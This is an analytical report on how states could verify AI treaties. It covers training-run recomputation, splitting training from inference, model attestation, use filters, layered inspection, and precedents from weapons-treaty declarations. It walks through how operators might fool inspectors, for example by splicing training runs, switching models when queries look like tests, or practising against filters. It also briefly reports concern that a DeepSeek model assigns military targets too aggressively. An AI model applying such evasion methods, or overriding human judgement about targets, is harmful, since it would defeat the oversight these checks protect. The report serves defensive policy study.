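Recomputation began as a way to check training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that for each large training run, developers keep a record that others could test later. Harack and colleagues build on that proposal and distinguish a training plan, a training transcript and a proof of training. The plan lists the data, algorithm and settings before the run starts. The transcript is the full record of the run, including checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The proof is evidence that the run recorded in the transcript produced the model.

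To test a transcript, the trusted computers load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data until the next checkpoint is due, and compare the result with the one on file. If a run has 1,000 such segments, repeating 59 of them takes about 6 per cent of the original computation and gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 5 per cent of the segments. Since the amount of computation can be calculated from the model's design and the data, an accurate transcript also shows whether the run stayed under the cap.

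A clever forger would falsify much less than 5 per cent of the segments. A developer could join parts of two different runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a random sample of 59 segments out of 1,000 would miss it 94 per cent of the time. Inspectors can counter this by running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. A developer might also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file. Inspectors can make forgery harder by requiring starting weights and a data order that the developer could not have chosen.

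Baker and colleagues report that limited experiments support some of these tests, but that new attacks remain possible. The random order also fails for models that generate their own training data as they learn, because the data do not exist in advance.

If inspectors see a transcript only after the training run, their warning may come too late, because the developer already has the model. Harack and colleagues describe keeping the chips locked until inspectors have approved the training plan. Inspectors could also test the model during training and stop the run if it develops a dangerous ability, but the tests would have to be fast and automatic. Running them on the operator's machines would let the operator study them, while sending the model elsewhere for testing would slow the training.

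### Telling training from inference

A simpler rule would allow some data centres to run models but not to train them. Inspectors could enforce it partly through the wiring. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough for receiving questions and sending answers, because text takes up little data. Training a large model across many groups involves sending much more data between them, because they must repeatedly exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights.

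If a hypothetical model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes, one full exchange of adjustments is two terabytes. That exchange would take 23 days over a connection that carries one megabyte a second, and a training run needs many exchanges. The same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of text a second, though. A group of 128 H100-class chips could still train a model by itself, but at 40 per cent utilisation it would take about seven months to reach 10^24 operations and 62 years to reach 10^26.

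Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect this kind of verification to be difficult, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less computation and less communication. Some training also looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and the output is mostly text. A data centre that never trains anything could therefore supply the attempts for a secret training run elsewhere.

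*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that existing prototypes for checking inference are probably loose enough for developers to work around. One reason is that they tolerate small mismatches, so an operator could hide data in outputs that differ slightly from the expected ones. The article considers stricter measures, such as accounting for nearly all of the chips' computation, wiping their memory every few minutes, or comparing outputs so strictly that almost no hidden data could get through. It estimates that any of these would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible.

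Accounting for a data centre's computation is difficult because utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that goes to useful work, varies widely. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 100 hours, and the operator declares work that required 1.3 × 10^23 operations. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40 per cent, the declared work accounts for about 90,000 of the 100,000 chip-hours. The other 10,000 might have gone to a secret project. But if utilisation is only 36 per cent, the declared work accounts for all 100,000. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it.

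Power meters and other sensors can help narrow down what a data centre is running, since different kinds of work use electricity in different patterns. They reveal little about the model or its users, so a wary state can accept them more easily, but they also reveal little about whether the work complies with detailed rules. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes this objection to relying only on totals, such as the computation used for training or the share used for inference. Accurate totals are enough to check a cap, but they do not identify a model.

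### Is it the registered model?

The register could hold a hash of each model's weights to make the sample deployment clause checkable. The trusted computers would load the registered weights, feed them the recorded questions and compare the answers. This would expose a completely different model almost at once. A lightly fine-tuned copy is harder to detect because it may answer most questions exactly as the original does, and inspectors who tolerate small mismatches may overlook the answers that differ.

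An operator could also write software that runs the registered model when a query looks like a test and another model otherwise. Sealing the traffic before inspectors choose which queries to check makes this risky for the operator, because the inspectors test real queries instead of sending their own. They would still have to examine the software as well as the answers.

Confidential computing is a faster method that some chips already support. The chip keeps data encrypted while it works and signs a statement about the software and model it has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes the method's limits. Users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, protection against someone with physical access is weak, and current versions are typically not practical for the largest models.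 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies. Baker and colleagues warn that some flaws may be fixable only by replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust the chip. The operator produces a mathematical proof that a certain model gave a certain answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answer. According to the FAR.AI account, researchers have been closing that gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

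Companies have their own reasons to want tools that prove which model is running, since an employee or intruder might tamper with a model that customers rely on. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights. This kind of verification may therefore become practical sooner than others, whether or not governments agree on a treaty.

### Bans on topics and users

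Knowing which model is running is enough to check compliance with a rule on deployment, but not with a rule on use. Harack and colleagues adapt their ideas about training to this problem. An inference plan states in advance which model will run, on which chips, and within what limits. The limits can cover the topics users may raise, the computation used for each answer and the rights of different groups of users. An inference transcript records an exchange, including at least the model's fingerprint, the input and the output. A proof of inference shows that the transcript is accurate, either through a quick signed statement from the chip or through slower, more robust methods such as recomputation.

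With these three pieces, two states could agree, for example, to block questions about building biological weapons. The agreement would require a filter that examines every question and answer. Inspectors would check that the filter is part of the approved software, then draw sealed transcripts at random to confirm it was running. In the neutral data centre, they could also run a slower, more thorough test on the sampled transcripts.

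Inspectors who check 10,000 queries out of a million have a 1 per cent chance of finding a single banned one. A filter checks all million, so its chance of stopping the banned query depends on how well it recognises the topic. Inspectors then only need to establish that the filter was always on, and 100 samples would almost certainly expose an operator that switched it off for 5 per cent of the traffic. But a filter slows every answer, and an operator with a copy can practise getting around it.

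Limits on who may use a model are harder to verify. A plan might reserve help with hacking for approved security researchers. A transcript could show which account asked for help, but not who was using the account or what that person did with the answer. Harack and colleagues say that such limits require a system for verifying users' identities, but they do not design one.

The scheme would only partly verify compliance with the sample use clause. Mass surveillance requires a lot of inference, so if 5 per cent of a data centre's work was summarising intercepted phone calls, a small sample would very probably include some. The inspectors would then have to know whether the police had grounds to suspect each caller, which they could not tell from the content of a query. Selecting a person for attack may take only a few queries, which a small sample could miss, and the human decision the clause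 requires happens outside the data centre.

Harack and colleagues consider deployment harder to regulate than development, because the records are more private and a small amount of use can do great harm. They suggest that states might agree to delay inspectors' access to transcripts until the information in them has become less sensitive. That could make an agreement acceptable to more governments, but a violation would then continue for at least as long as the delay.

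### Six layers of evidence

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent ones, which they call layers. One uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three depend on people.

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Untrusted makers, and flaws that owners may be unable to repair |
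| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declaration | The fastest connections are very hard to tap |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total activity | Small projects can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
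| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no consent | Other states may be unable to check it |

Each layer is supposed to answer four questions: whether declared work took place as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the state will build a secret data centre, and better taps at the declared sites will not help detect it.

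The layers can also protect one another. To defeat the chips' security features, a state would need specialists to find a flaw and perhaps technicians to tamper with the machines, and any of them might reveal the plan. One academic told Baker and colleagues that only a handful of US groups do very good research on attacking hardware, and that they all know each other. Inspectors could plausibly identify most such people and give them a chance to report in private.

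To protect informants, the operator would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long they talked. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, so inspectors would have many people to interview. Baker and colleagues think some managers and maintenance staff could remain even if AI takes over much of the work.

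Layers of verification together catch more violations when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently miss a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. But suppose two of them are whistleblowing and interviews, and the state uses a small team loyal enough to defeat both. Those two layers then succeed or fail together, so the chance that all three miss the violation rises to 9 per cent.

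The six layers are also meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. For projects of this size, they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with much less preparation. Most of the layers are of little use for small deployments, which may be enough for a banned use.

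### Prototypes and costs

Some of the equipment looks cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outer connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the site's price upfront, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing users' queries for a month would add on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of answering them, because running a large model costs far more than saving text.

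A connection between servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap on it could keep only samples of the data. Connections between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Precise power measurements might require millions of sensors, one for every chip.

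Engineers have begun to test parts of the procedure. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes.

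Amodo gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either project, so nobody can say how many samples a real inspection would need. The percentages from the sampling formula are therefore the best inspectors could achieve with a perfect test. At the May 2026 meeting, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of answers varying between runs, and Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on recognising types of computation from power use. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that many of the approaches are not yet ready for large-scale use.

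Baker and colleagues say that nobody has solved the basic problem of showing, from the data passing between chips, that a data centre ran only the program its operator declared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a complete design based on taps, random samples and isolated computers. The design is meant to cover approved models and banned uses as well as training. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace recomputation in this design if they mature.

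Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might be able to develop and install separate devices, such as taps, in as little as several months of focused work. New functions inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware.

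## What a banned use leaves for other states to see

The sample use clause forbids selecting people for attack without a human decision on each person, and monitoring a population without individual suspicion. Inspectors in a declared data centre may one day be able to confirm which model ran and what its users asked, but that would not settle whether a state had broken the clause. In both banned uses, someone collects data, a model processes it, an official receives the result, and someone acts on it. To detect a violation, another state has to observe something at one of these four steps that would look different if the use were lawful.

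Suppose an army assesses 100,000 people a day in a war zone. It gathers drone video, phone locations and intercepted messages, and a model summarises each person's file and recommends whom to attack. The army complies with the clause if an officer studies each recommended name before approving a strike, but not if the officer approves the list unread. For surveillance, suppose a police force uses a model to search camera footage, travel records and messages. It complies if it starts with a suspect rather than everyone in the city.

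### Collecting the data

Other states can see much of the equipment an army uses to find targets. Satellites follow known orbits, radar can track drones, and a rival may have a good idea of what both can photograph. But an army that obeys the clause needs the same pictures. It may even need more of them, because an officer needs evidence to judge each person.

Anyone walking down the street can see surveillance cameras. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write in *China's Military AI Wish List* that most, if not all, large Chinese cities have cameras that can recognise people by their faces or the way they walk. The police can use the same cameras to look for one wanted man or to follow everybody, and the difference is in what they tell the software to do.

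Storage capacity is just as ambiguous. In one request that Probasco and colleagues found, the Chinese military wanted room for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. Those faces could be the population of a city or a few thousand people photographed repeatedly. The second is plausible because most of the military's camera requests concerned the security of its bases.

If the clause banned collecting data on people nobody suspects, a city full of face-recognition cameras would be close to direct evidence of a violation. But the sample clause bans monitoring, so a government can answer that it stores the footage and looks at it only when it has a suspect.

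### Querying the model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces averaging a little less than a word. For each token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every weight it uses. Some models use only part of their weights at a time, and engineers call the ones in use active parameters. The computation needed is therefore roughly

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

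If the army's model has 100 billion active parameters and each file is 2,000 tokens long, processing 100,000 files a day takes 2 × 10^11 operations per token times 2 × 10^8 tokens, or 4 × 10^19 operations. Answering queries often uses chips less efficiently than training does, so this estimate uses 10 per cent utilisation instead of 40. At that rate an H100-class chip completes about 8.6 × 10^18 operations a day, and the army needs five of them. Including their share of the server, they draw about 7 kilowatts, as much as three electric kettles. In a year they would do about one seven-thousandth of the work of a training run at the limit in the sample training clause.

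The same calculation for surveillance, with one file a day on each person, gives a wider range.

| People assessed each day | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 7 kW |
| 10 million | 460 | 650 kW |
| 1.4 billion | 65,000 | 91 MW |

These figures are for text only. Video would take more computing power, and a model that stores many more weights than it uses at once may need extra chips to hold them. Even so, a state could assess about 150 million people a day before the site reached 10 megawatts, the size above which satellites reliably detect data centres. A government that watched 1.4 billion people this way would need a site large enough for other states to find. It could use a smaller site if it screened everyone with a small model and passed only the files that model flagged to the large one. Screening everyone with a model of one billion active parameters would take about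 650 chips.

Armies do order chips in such small numbers. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese language models, of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. There is no sign that it meant to use them to choose targets, but on the assumptions above, sixteen chips running the larger model could process about 490,000 personal files a day. MIRI's draft treaty would allow clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored buildings.

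An inspecting state that somehow obtained the queries themselves still might not be able to tell whether the use was banned. Harack and colleagues point out that the same exchange with a model can be lawful or banned depending on its context. In their example, a hired security tester and a criminal might use identical words to search for software flaws. Likewise, an army that reviews every name and an army that reviews none could both ask which people in a set of files are probably commanders, and they would get the same answers.

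### The decision and the action

The model's recommendations then go to an officer over a military network. Another state might intercept them or hear about them from an informant. Much of what outsiders know about this step in Israel's war in Gaza came from insiders. An intercepted message would show a list of names followed by an approval, whether or not the officer had weighed each case.

The number of approvals can hint at how carefully an officer reviews each name. An officer who approves 100 names in an eight-hour shift has just under five minutes for each, and one who approves 1,000 has about 29 seconds. But the other state must know how many officers share the job to calculate this, and a slow pace doesn't prove that they considered each name. The officer also needs enough information to disagree with the model and enough authority to reject a name without being punished.

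The strike looks the same either way, and surveillance may involve no visible act. The police break the clause as soon as they monitor people without suspicion, even if they never arrest anybody. Any arrest may come years later, and the police can give another reason for it.

Whether a use is banned therefore depends on its purpose, on who authorised it and on what grounds, and on whether a human really made the decision, none of which chips record. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements solely about intentions or beliefs from their study because they consider them unverifiable even in theory. Drafters could try to require a document in place of each hidden fact, such as a written reason for every name on a target list or a warrant for every person under surveillance. Inspectors with access could then check that the documents exist and match the queries. But an officer can copy the same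 reason onto every form, and a compliant judge can sign a warrant for a whole city.

### Why deployment is harder to govern than development

In an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study, Harack and colleagues give four reasons why deployment is generally harder to regulate than development. Their reasons concern all kinds of use, including help with biological weapons and hacking, and do not apply equally to targeting and surveillance.

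People use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, so it is hard to design rules and checks that suit every context. This is a serious problem for military targeting, because the model might run at a headquarters, in a vehicle or aboard a drone, and might do lawful work on the same machine an hour later. Mass surveillance is less scattered, because most of the data comes from fixed cameras and telephone companies, and the police have to bring it together somewhere. However, the legal ground for watching each person varies from case to case.

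Checking use also exposes more private and secret information than checking development. A target file may reveal which phones an army has tapped, and the army will want to protect that source long after the strike. Inspectors checking whether the police had grounds to read someone's messages might have to read those messages too, which would expose the person's private life to a second government.

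Harack and colleagues also argue that inspectors must examine a large share of AI use because even a small amount can do great harm. This is true of targeting, where a single query can put a person on a list, but not of mass surveillance, which is harmful because it covers so many people.

Their remaining concern is speed, because most methods of proving what a model did take many times longer than running it. If proving an answer took 100 times as much computation as producing it, inspectors would need 500 chips to check all the targeting work done on the army's five chips, and a government can afford that many. For a daily file on 1.4 billion people, they would need 6.5 million chips, so they would have to check only a sample. Faster proofs would help in both cases, but even a perfect proof that the model recommended a name would not show that an officer considered it.

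The study's overall ratings reflect a similar divide:

| What the agreement regulates | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" applies to inference as well as training, so it includes rules on which models may run and which topics their output may cover. The rating for weapons improves less because a state would have to show a potential enemy how its weapons work. Harack and colleagues consider it hardest to prove that a state used a weapon lawfully.

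Software that draws up target lists does not fit neatly into either row. It is not a weapon, and it may well run in a data centre. But the better rating would help only if the army used a site that inspectors could visit, and an army that needs only five chips can keep them in its own headquarters.

### What an army tries to buy

Some of the best public evidence about military AI in a closed country comes from its purchasing. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA hoped to attract companies that had not worked with it before, which probably explains why it described sensitive projects in detail. The researchers found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and read many themselves.

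The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, including one for better recognition of camouflaged personnel, and a few concerned damage assessment. An army needs these capabilities for lawful targeting too. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also have AI systems that support military decisions, so having one would hardly indicate a violation.

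The surveillance requests are no easier to interpret. In one, the PLA wanted an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts on Chinese social media and any sign that they gambled or used software to get around internet controls. This could be ordinary vetting if those people are soldiers with access to secrets, but it could break the clause if they are civilians whom nobody suspects. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whom the PLA meant to watch with such tools.

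A request also shows only what somebody wanted. Many of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure how many the PLA adopted. Contract awards are better evidence because they name a supplier that agreed to deliver. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 winners, of which 1,222 won only one contract. No intelligence service could follow all these suppliers closely, though each has employees who might talk about the work.

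Other researchers have run into the same limit. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products existed (published in the Taipei Times, 2025), and how widely China has deployed them is a state secret. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) says only that the PLA is likely to be using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence work. McFaul and Bresnick favour tighter export controls, which gives them reason to stress the PLA's use of American chips, but they acknowledge that their documents do not show how many it uses. They also report that most of the chip requests they reviewed were for on-premises use, meaning the PLA would run the chips at its own sites.

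Analysts also have to know what to look for. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred such documents would be one in 45,000.

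A request for targeting software is weak evidence that an army lets software choose whom to attack. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an army does this, and then finds that it has published a request for target-recognition software. If 90 per cent of violating armies and 60 per cent of complying ones would publish such a request, her estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. A leaked order to approve target lists unread would be much stronger evidence. If such an order would surface from 30 per cent of violating armies and, through forgery or misunderstanding, from 1 per cent of complying ones, it should raise her estimate from 20 to 88 per cent.

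Procurement evidence may also become scarce. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other states would find it hard to check an accusation based on them. A treaty would give armies another reason to keep such requests secret, since a rival could use published ones as evidence of a violation.

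### Doctrine, parades and exercises

Military writing can reveal what officers would like to do. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. These writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and many feared that China was still behind. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values AI decision support partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officer corps. Those doubts could be a motive for relying on software over human judgement, but they are also a good reason to give officers better information.

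The literature that Cheung and Lau reviewed is fairly cautious about reducing human control. Some Chinese military researchers warn that one DeepSeek model can assign targets too aggressively, and others worry that opaque reasoning could erode human oversight of lethal operations. Institutes that support using DeepSeek still want safeguards to preserve human authority. An inspecting state could take some comfort from this, but journal articles don't bind military units, and a unit under fire may not follow even orders to keep humans in control.

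Chinese writing about the police is more revealing. One article praises DeepSeek for identifying emerging trouble spots from traffic, online behaviour and demographic data so that police can act before anything happens. This is close to what the surveillance half of the clause forbids. Cheung and Lau also report that police are trying out DeepSeek in video systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. However, most of these projects are still pilots, and the police mainly use the model for basic tasks such as drafting documents. A government that had signed the clause would presumably discourage such articles, so there would be less of this evidence once the practice was banned.

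Parades and exercises reveal more about an army's equipment than about how it decides to attack. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the uncrewed ground vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft that China displayed in September 2025. Spectators could count them, but could not see what software they carried or who would approve their attacks. A rival might learn a little more by timing an exercise. If drones repeatedly hit new targets within a second or two of detecting them, nobody can have considered each target. A longer interval would not prove that someone had, because an army that knows it is being watched can add a delay.

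### Does regulating use work better?

Harack and colleagues prefer agreements on how states produce AI to agreements on what they do with it, much as a treaty might limit coal and steel instead of tanks. Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, argues instead in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate the use of AI, as they already do in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine, but cannot stop the worldwide development of more capable models.

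His claim about use applies within a single jurisdiction, where the state can enforce its rules by compelling disclosure. He explains that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives supervisors leverage over them. Similarly, if a company uses AI to choose staff, a rejected applicant may be able to sue, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. But an army does not need a licence from a rival state, people on its target list cannot ask to see their files, and a court cannot seize records from another country's defence ministry.

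Koonin's main argument against regulating development is that it has no physical signature like that of a uranium enrichment plant. He writes that nobody can distinguish the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from a weather forecast. He is probably right about what outsiders can see of a model that size. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 megawatts for 90 days, which is too little for satellites to find reliably. But a run of 10^26 operations needs about 45 megawatts, and other states can find a site of that size even if they need access to learn what its chips are doing. Koonin's objection applies far more strongly to a rule on what an army does with five chips, because that use has much less of a physical signature than a large training run.

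He also expects states to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and to abandon those that require a lot, and he thinks compliance would in practice be optional for authoritarian governments. This applies to military uses at least as much as to training. States also have less reason to devote intelligence resources to catching a rival that spies on its own citizens, or to accept losses to punish it, because such spying does not directly threaten them.

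Koonin is more persuasive on the politics. Limits on development could delay new medicines, better weather forecasts and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and many others would oppose them. A ban on attacking people before anyone has reviewed their cases would not harm these groups. He therefore supports narrow agreements between states on a few dangerous applications, including lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and says that such agreements are easier to verify.

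He does not explain how one state would check whether another's soldiers had meaningful control. His template is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, in which manufacturers compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Screening works because the customer has to send the order to a company that can refuse it. An army with its own copy of a model's weights and a handful of chips does not have to send its target files to anyone.

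## What states report about themselves, and what can be checked

A treaty could require an army to report how it uses AI without requiring it to show anyone its target files. Many arms control treaties require declarations, in which a state formally lists its own sites or activities. A declaration alone is weak evidence, because a government that breaks a rule will usually file the same statement as one that keeps it. It becomes useful when others can compare it with something the state does not control, such as a satellite photograph or a supplier's sales records. The comparison may show that the declaration is correct, but it is usually harder to show that it is complete, with nothing left out.

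### Nuclear material has to add up

Most countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the plants that hold it, to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors check an account for each plant:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80 should have 520 left. If inspectors measure only 510, ten kilograms are unaccounted for, and the agency assumes that eight could be enough for a bomb. But the gap may also be a measurement error or material stuck in the pipes. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, so inspectors there also depend on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

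These accounts cover only what a government has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings of the same complex. In response, the agency's members approved a model agreement in 1997 called the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit at short notice. The longer list is harder to falsify because its parts have to fit together. For example, inspectors would have questions if a mine produced far more uranium than the declared plants use.

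North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, did not match the physical evidence. The government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant, and laboratories found signs of several operations over several years. Some plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate that North Korea could not change, so a laboratory can estimate when someone last purified it. North Korea then refused access to two sites where buried waste might have shown how much plutonium it had made.

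### A chemical ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for the sample use clause, because it defines banned weapons by their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now make it in bulk for plastics.

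Inspectors cannot observe what a country intends to do with a chemical, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention set rules based on lists and amounts. Three schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest schedule, which includes sarin, and only for a few purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Holding 50 tonnes of sarin would therefore be a violation whatever the stated purpose. Companies report their work with the other listed chemicals above set thresholds. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then visit some of the plants to compare them with the reports and to look for chemicals that should not be there.

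The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice visits, called challenge inspections, that could find what a declaration leaves out, but no government demanded one in the first 25 years. A government that demands one risks being wrong, and may have to reveal how it learned of the site. Inspectors have made some progress without such visits. After Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, inspectors found traces that its declaration did not explain, and Syria amended the declaration repeatedly.

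The test of quantity applies only partly to AI. By the earlier arithmetic, a police ministry needs about five chips to monitor 100,000 suspects. If it claimed to be doing that but used 65,000 chips, enough to monitor 1.4 billion people, it would have to explain the difference. The test doesn't help with targeting, because the army in the earlier example needs five chips whether its officers study the list or approve it unread.

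### Biological reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also defines its ban by purpose, and it still has no verification system. Quantities are less revealing in biology because a laboratory can grow a large culture from a single vial. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the convention stopped in 2001, as *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts. The report comes from CBW Events, the analyst Richard Guthrie's reporting service on chemical and biological weapons diplomacy.

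The parties do exchange annual reports, which they agreed on in 1986 and call confidence-building measures. Six forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publication, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva, collects them. Its background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025) gives the total for 2025 up to mid-September. The other figures in this table come from a machine transcript of a talk the unit's chief gave in August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

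| Reporting record in 2025 | Parties | Share of all 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed by 12 September | 108 | 57% |
| Filed by the 15 April deadline | 67 | 35% |
| Filed in every one of the past six years | 63 | 33% |
| Had never filed | 35 | 19% |

Participation is improving. Governments filed 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, when about 60 per cent of the parties filed. As of 2020, 62 parties had never filed one.

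Few people seem to read the reports. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for them. About four of these officials (7 per cent) regularly read other countries' reports, while 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. The sample was small and not necessarily representative, but one would expect these officials to be the most interested. The public could not read most of the reports instead, because 65 per cent of those filed by August 2025 were open only to other parties.

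Careful readers still could not verify much from these reports. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to assess compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also question whether the reports are complete and accurate. The support unit's chief told delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". A government can compare another's list of laboratories with satellite images or scientific papers, but it has no right to send anyone inside.

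A working group has been trying since 2023 to agree on improvements, possibly including legally binding ones. Its 2025 sessions ended in procedural deadlock, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. By August 2026, delegates had formally agreed on about 90 per cent of a draft report, but the United States was still questioning the words "legally binding" in the part on verification. On 7 December 2026, the group opens its last scheduled session before the 2027 review conference.

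The bans on chemical and biological weapons both depend on purpose, so their legal wording does little to explain why inspectors check only chemical declarations. Under the chemical treaty, governments accepted inspectors and found amounts worth measuring. A rule on how armies use AI would start without accepted inspectors or amounts worth measuring.

### Declarations under the three sample clauses

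Under the sample training clause, a government could declare its large data centres, the chips in each one, and every approved training run. Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China shows how others might use this information. It sets no cap and forbids only large training runs that a party has not declared in advance or has not allowed others to monitor. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what would follow. Daley considers this weaker than a cap, but an undeclared run would be a violation whatever its purpose, so the secretariat would not have to argue about motives.

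Suppose a country declares 200,000 H100-class chips, which should draw about 280 megawatts, but factory and customs records suggest that it has 230,000. The missing 30,000, working together, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 96 days. They might equally be scrapped or in small companies, so the gap would justify questions and perhaps a visit, but not yet an accusation. In a country with 2.3 million chips, a 2 per cent error in the sales records would be 46,000 chips, more than enough for a forbidden run. Chip accounts therefore have the same weakness as plutonium accounts at a large plant. Satellites provide a separate check because they can detect a large cooling system at an undeclared address, which would need an explanation even if the totals matched.

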